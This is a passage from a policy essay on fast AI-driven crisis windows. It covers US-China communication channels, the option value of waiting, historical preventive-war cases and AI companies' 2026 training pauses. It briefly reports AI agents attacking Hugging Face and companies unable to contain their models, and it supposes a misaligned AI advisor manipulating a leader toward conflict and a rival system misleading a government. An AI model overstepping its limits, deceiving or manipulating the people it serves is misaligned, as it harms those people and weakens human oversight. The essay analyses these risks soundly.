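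If OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese hospital instead of Hugging Face in July, Beijing might have thought the attack was deliberate and started preparing a response. With a working channel, Washington could have explained that it was an accident, but only once OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents, a week after the attack ended. Beijing could have used the channel to ask on the first day whether an American company was running a test, but the answer would have depended on how quickly that company could find out. A channel therefore shortens the delay between one government learning something and the other hearing it, but it can't make up for slow detection inside a company.

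The channel could still prevent a very bad decision in the days after an attack if each side believed the other. But a government that had attacked deliberately would also say it was an accident. Logs that the victim could compare with its own records would be more convincing than a phone call, but sending them might reveal how a company's systems work. Triolo expects that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

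### Would people use the extra time to think?

People often use the time a machine saves to do more. Traders used faster connections to compete for the same profits in less time, and the hospital where AI sped up radiation planning used the time saved to treat more patients. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so they can act before their adversaries.

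A government can protect some time by deciding in advance how to use it. In the 72-hour example, AI help leaves 41 hours to spare. A standing rule could reserve 24 of them for staff to look for flaws in the plan and options it left out, unless evidence showed that the window was closing early. The rule binds only the government that adopts it, and waiting the extra day does little harm if the rival can't use it to get stronger. A 12-hour window would leave no spare time to reserve.

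When the rival does gain from each hour of delay, restraint by one side isn't enough. A trader who waited a tenth of a second while everyone else traded continuously would lose. The exchange has to impose the interval on every trader, and no authority can impose a similar delay on the United States and China. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, welcomed dialogue with China but said that it must not "drift toward global governance".

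The two presidents have at least discussed limiting military AI. After they met again in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not take major military actions autonomously, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. Even if both sides kept to the agreement, an officer could comply by approving an AI's plan within seconds. To give that officer time, the agreement would have to set a minimum interval before certain actions, and each side would need a way to tell whether the other was observing it.

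Rules are easier to enforce when they apply to a resource that rival AI systems need. If a cloud company makes every customer wait a day for a large increase in computing power, it slows any AI system that rents from it, whether or not that system has agreed to the delay. The delay wouldn't affect a rival that owned its data centres, and other rivals could avoid it by renting elsewhere unless the other large cloud companies had the same rule.

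## When is it better to let a window close?

A government that can't make a window last longer can still decline to use it. Suppose an AI has given the leader in the 12-hour example a plan to cut the power to one of the two competing systems, which would give the other a lasting advantage. The plan depends on a forecast of what the other system will do once it is ahead, and she can't check that forecast before the deadline. If the forecast is wrong, cutting the power may put the more dangerous system in charge for good. If she does nothing, the two systems may go on competing, and she may get another chance to act.

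A leader who refuses to act is still exercising control, as Rosenbacke and colleagues define it, even if she misses an opportunity. Whether refusing is a good decision depends on what she could learn by waiting and how likely she is to get a second chance.

### What waiting is worth

Economists worked out the value of waiting by studying decisions about land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody knows how much people will value it later. A government that leaves the area alone can still develop it next year, but it can't undo the development afterward.

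Say a dam would be worth 110 but would destroy a valley that will turn out to be worth either 200 or nothing, with equal probability. Building now gains 110 and loses 100 on average, for an expected net gain of 10. But if people will know the valley's value in a year, they can wait and build only if it proves worthless. Waiting gives them a 50 per cent chance of gaining 110 and otherwise changes nothing, so it is worth 55 on average, ignoring any losses from delay. The difference of 45 is the *option value* of waiting, which is the value of keeping a choice open until better information arrives.

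Arrow and Fisher showed that a planner should count this value even if she doesn't mind taking risks. In *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974), Claude Henry similarly showed that planners who replace uncertain amounts with their averages, as in the first calculation, will choose irreversible actions too often.

The dam can always wait a year, but a fast window may never come again. In another invented example, a successful intervention is worth 100, and a failed one costs 300 because the wrong system gains a permanent advantage. Doing nothing is worth zero. The AI's advice is sound with probability 0.8, so acting now is worth

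0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20.

If the leader waits for a second window, her staff can check the advice in the meantime, and it will then be sound with probability 0.95. Acting then would be worth 80, but the second window comes only with probability *r*, so waiting is worth 80*r*. Waiting is better than acting now if *r* exceeds 0.25.

| What the leader assumes | Acting now | Waiting |
|---|---:|---:|
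| *r* is 0.5 | 20 | 40 |
| *r* is 0.5, and waiting costs 25 | 20 | 15 |
| *r* is 0.5, and her staff learn nothing while they wait | 20 | 10 |
| *r* is 0.5, and getting no second window costs 100 | 20 | −10 |

If a government's staff learn nothing while it waits, waiting is no better than acting now, however likely a second window is. A government that lets a window close and then turns to other business gives up the opportunity for nothing.

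The example also assumes that the leader knows how good the advice is. The figure of 0.8 might come from tests on ordinary crises, or from the advisor itself. If she thinks there is also a 10 per cent chance that the advisor is misaligned and its plan would harm her, the chance that the plan is sound falls to 0.72, and acting now is worth −12. Doing nothing would then be better, even if she were certain never to get a second window. With these payoffs, acting now is better than doing nothing only if the advice is more than 75 per cent likely to be sound.

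A smaller action may be better than either choice. If a six-hour power cut cost 10 and was certain to preserve the opening until staff had checked the plan, she could expect a gain of 70. The power cut would be a poor choice if it warned the rival and gave it a reason to move its work elsewhere.

### Do leaders seize the openings they get?

In *Windows of opportunity* (1984), the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow was sceptical that states usually take advantage of such windows. Levy points out in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* that Lebow's comparison is more about states that had a military advantage than states that feared losing one. A leader in a fast window may be in both positions, because her advantage will disappear when the rival recovers.

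The United States was in a similar position after the Second World War, when it alone had nuclear weapons. According to *Historical Trends on Preemption*, Bertrand Russell, Winston Churchill and others saw a logic in preventive war against the Soviet Union before that monopoly ended. The United States did not attack, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. No nuclear war has followed, which makes restraint look right, but Rendall and colleagues think deterrence is almost certain to fail in the long run and warn that its success so far should not make us complacent.

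Leaders may hold back partly because an advantage feels less useful to them than it looks to analysts. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) examines four crises, including the Cuban Missile Crisis, that people often cite as proof that nuclear superiority gives a state leverage. It concludes that the leaders responsible for nuclear decisions did not experience superiority as a source of leverage.

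Leaders are more likely to act when they believe they won't get another chance. *Time Pressure and War Initiation* (Paul, 1995) describes how Japan attacked Russia in 1904, while Japan still had a naval advantage. By 1905, Russia would have had at least 12 modern battleships in the Pacific to Japan's seven. Many Japanese leaders had wanted to attack in 1895 and 1902, but Japan held back because its forces were not strong enough. Egypt planned a war against Israel in 1971, put it off because Soviet weapons had not arrived, and attacked in 1973 once they had. Both countries let one window close and were better prepared when they got a second.

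Japan's leaders used the same reasoning in 1941. In July, the navy's chief, Osami Nagano, argued that Japan had a chance of beating the United States but that its chances would shrink as American defences grew. He was right about the trend, but Japan still lost the war. Even if a leader's chances will be worse next year, they may not be good enough now. *Why Nations Still Fight* (Lebow, 2025) finds that states that start wars tend to lose them or fail to achieve their political goals, and that their leaders often miscalculate.

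Some windows turn out not to exist. In the 1970s, many Americans feared a "window of vulnerability" in which Soviet missiles would threaten US forces. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) concludes that the United States had seriously overestimated those missiles. An AI advisor could similarly overestimate a rival system, and a government that waited might discover the error.

Paul chose cases in which leaders mostly went to war, so his article can't show how often they let windows close. The European great powers considered preventive war several times between 1871 and 1913 and rejected it each time. *The Past and Future of War* identifies the most aggressive states as rising powers seeking recognition and dominant powers seeking hegemony. Fear of a closing window may therefore explain fewer wars than leaders' statements suggest. These windows lasted for months or years, which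 gave leaders time to argue and change their minds. Someone with 12 hours to act would have much less chance to get over their initial alarm.

### The case for acting

The window that is closing may be the last one. Rendall and colleagues oppose racing to build superintelligence, but they accept that people would have a chance of stopping a hostile one only before it became superintelligent. If a rival system is improving quickly, *r* could be close to zero, and people who waited for better advice might get it too late to use it.

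Waiting could also leave people worse off than they are now, because a rival that survives may consolidate its power. In the last row of the table, that outcome costs 100. If it costs *L*, waiting is better than acting now only when

*r* > (20 + *L*) / (80 + *L*).

With *L* at 100, *r* must be above 0.67. If letting the rival consolidate is as bad as a failed intervention, *L* is 300 and *r* must be above 0.84. If there is also no chance of a second window, the leader should act even on poor advice, because she can't make the outcome worse. Arrow and Fisher's argument favours waiting when only action is irreversible, but it is much weaker when doing nothing can be irreversible too.

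Leaders who refused to wait have sometimes done well. In late 1990, after Iraq had invaded Kuwait, General Colin Powell argued for containing Iraq with economic and military pressure, which he thought might take a year or two to work. President George H. W. Bush replied that there wasn't enough time politically, and the coalition he led drove Iraq out of Kuwait early the next year. Bush's window was closing because he expected to lose support at home and among allies, and more intelligence about Iraq would not have changed that.

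Promises from the rival may not help either, because a system that expects to recover has little reason to keep them. The leader could ask the rival to hand over something immediately, such as control of its remaining hardware, but she would have to ask while it was still weak.

Her restraint might also leave the opening to a less careful government. Rendall and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious party determines the outcome for everyone. The cautious government would then have changed who acted without preventing the action. It could do more good by telling the other government why it doubted the plan, although that would be hard if the two were enemies.

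Some people argue that a country should seize every advantage so that it can be careful later. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that if the United States had a healthy lead in AI, it could give up part of that lead to do more safety work. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes both that China would not start a war to prevent such a lead and that the American government would want to use it for safety. They add that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home.

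Levy's account of preventive war suggests that leaders find the case for acting most persuasive when they expect to decline quickly, end up far behind, face a war later anyway, and win one now at an acceptable cost. A contest with a fast-improving AI system could easily meet the first two conditions. Leaders can badly misjudge the other two. In 1912, Germany's chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, called war unavoidable and said "the sooner the better". Germany went to war two years later and lost. An AI advisor could push its user to act by persuading her that a conflict was inevitable, without having to invent an opportunity.

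The leader would probably also get her estimates of *r* and *L* from the advisor whose plan she doubts. Her staff could estimate both before any crisis, for several kinds of rival, and write down how sure they would need to be before recommending an irreversible step. If the advisor then reported that this was the last chance to act, she could at least ask what had changed since those estimates.

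### Slowing down in 2026

AI companies gave up some speed in 2026, a partial test of restraint. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry must improve its most capable systems more slowly. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and that Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. This access could help people find problems sooner, but the commitments don't require either company to slow down.

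Rosenbacke and colleagues explain that a company would hesitate to go further alone because it could lose years of work and its place among the leaders while the others carried on, and the world would be no safer. Amodei says that a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far companies in democracies can slow down, and he thinks the more ambitious global agreements are unlikely.

Companies have stopped some work without waiting for an agreement. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that OpenAI held back its largest planned training run of one kind until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had stopped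 training its latest models again and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

These pauses show that companies will accept delays when their own systems have caused trouble. But a company that keeps training a model it can't contain risks another break-in, which gives it a selfish reason to stop. So the pauses are weaker evidence that a company would hold back just because the whole industry was moving too fast.

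The main objection to a wider slowdown was that rivals would benefit. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump, who claimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that the United States would stay ahead of China. In August, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for measures that would "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". In September, after Amodei's essay, ETV Bharat reported that Zuckerberg had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns. He therefore seems to accept that a single company should sometimes wait, but not that the whole industry should.

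Trump's argument depends on China trying to win the same race. Rendall and colleagues see little public evidence that China is racing to superintelligence, and warn that American talk of a race could push it into one. If they are right, the United States would give up less by slowing down than Trump suggests. But a secret Chinese programme would leave little public evidence, so neither side can be very confident.

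Mutual restraint would answer much of the objection, and rivals have managed it before. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. But inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can measure an AI system's capabilities. Rendall and colleagues also expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would make any limit harder to enforce. They think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if limits on development failed, because whoever deployed a superintelligent system first would then be more likely to know how to align it.

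### Pausing development and passing up an opening

The economic argument for waiting supports most pauses in training more strongly than it supports passing up a chance to act against a vulnerable rival system. This is because a company that pauses still has its staff, data and computers, and can usually start again next month, while a government that lets a rival system recover may never find it vulnerable again. The exception is a pause that lets a competitor gain a lead the company can't close.

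A company also learns more by waiting than a government does. It can study its own model, read the model's records and repeat its tests. A government has to learn about a rival's system from outside, and that system may be trying to mislead it. If a delay raised the chance of sound advice only from 0.8 to 0.85, acting in the second window would be worth 40 instead of 80. Waiting would then be better only if *r* was above 0.5, twice the earlier threshold.

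Two companies can also pause on similar terms and give up roughly as much as each other. But when one rival is briefly vulnerable, only the side with the advantage gives anything up by holding back. It could ask the rival to show the same restraint if their positions were ever reversed, but the rival would then be stronger and could ignore the request.
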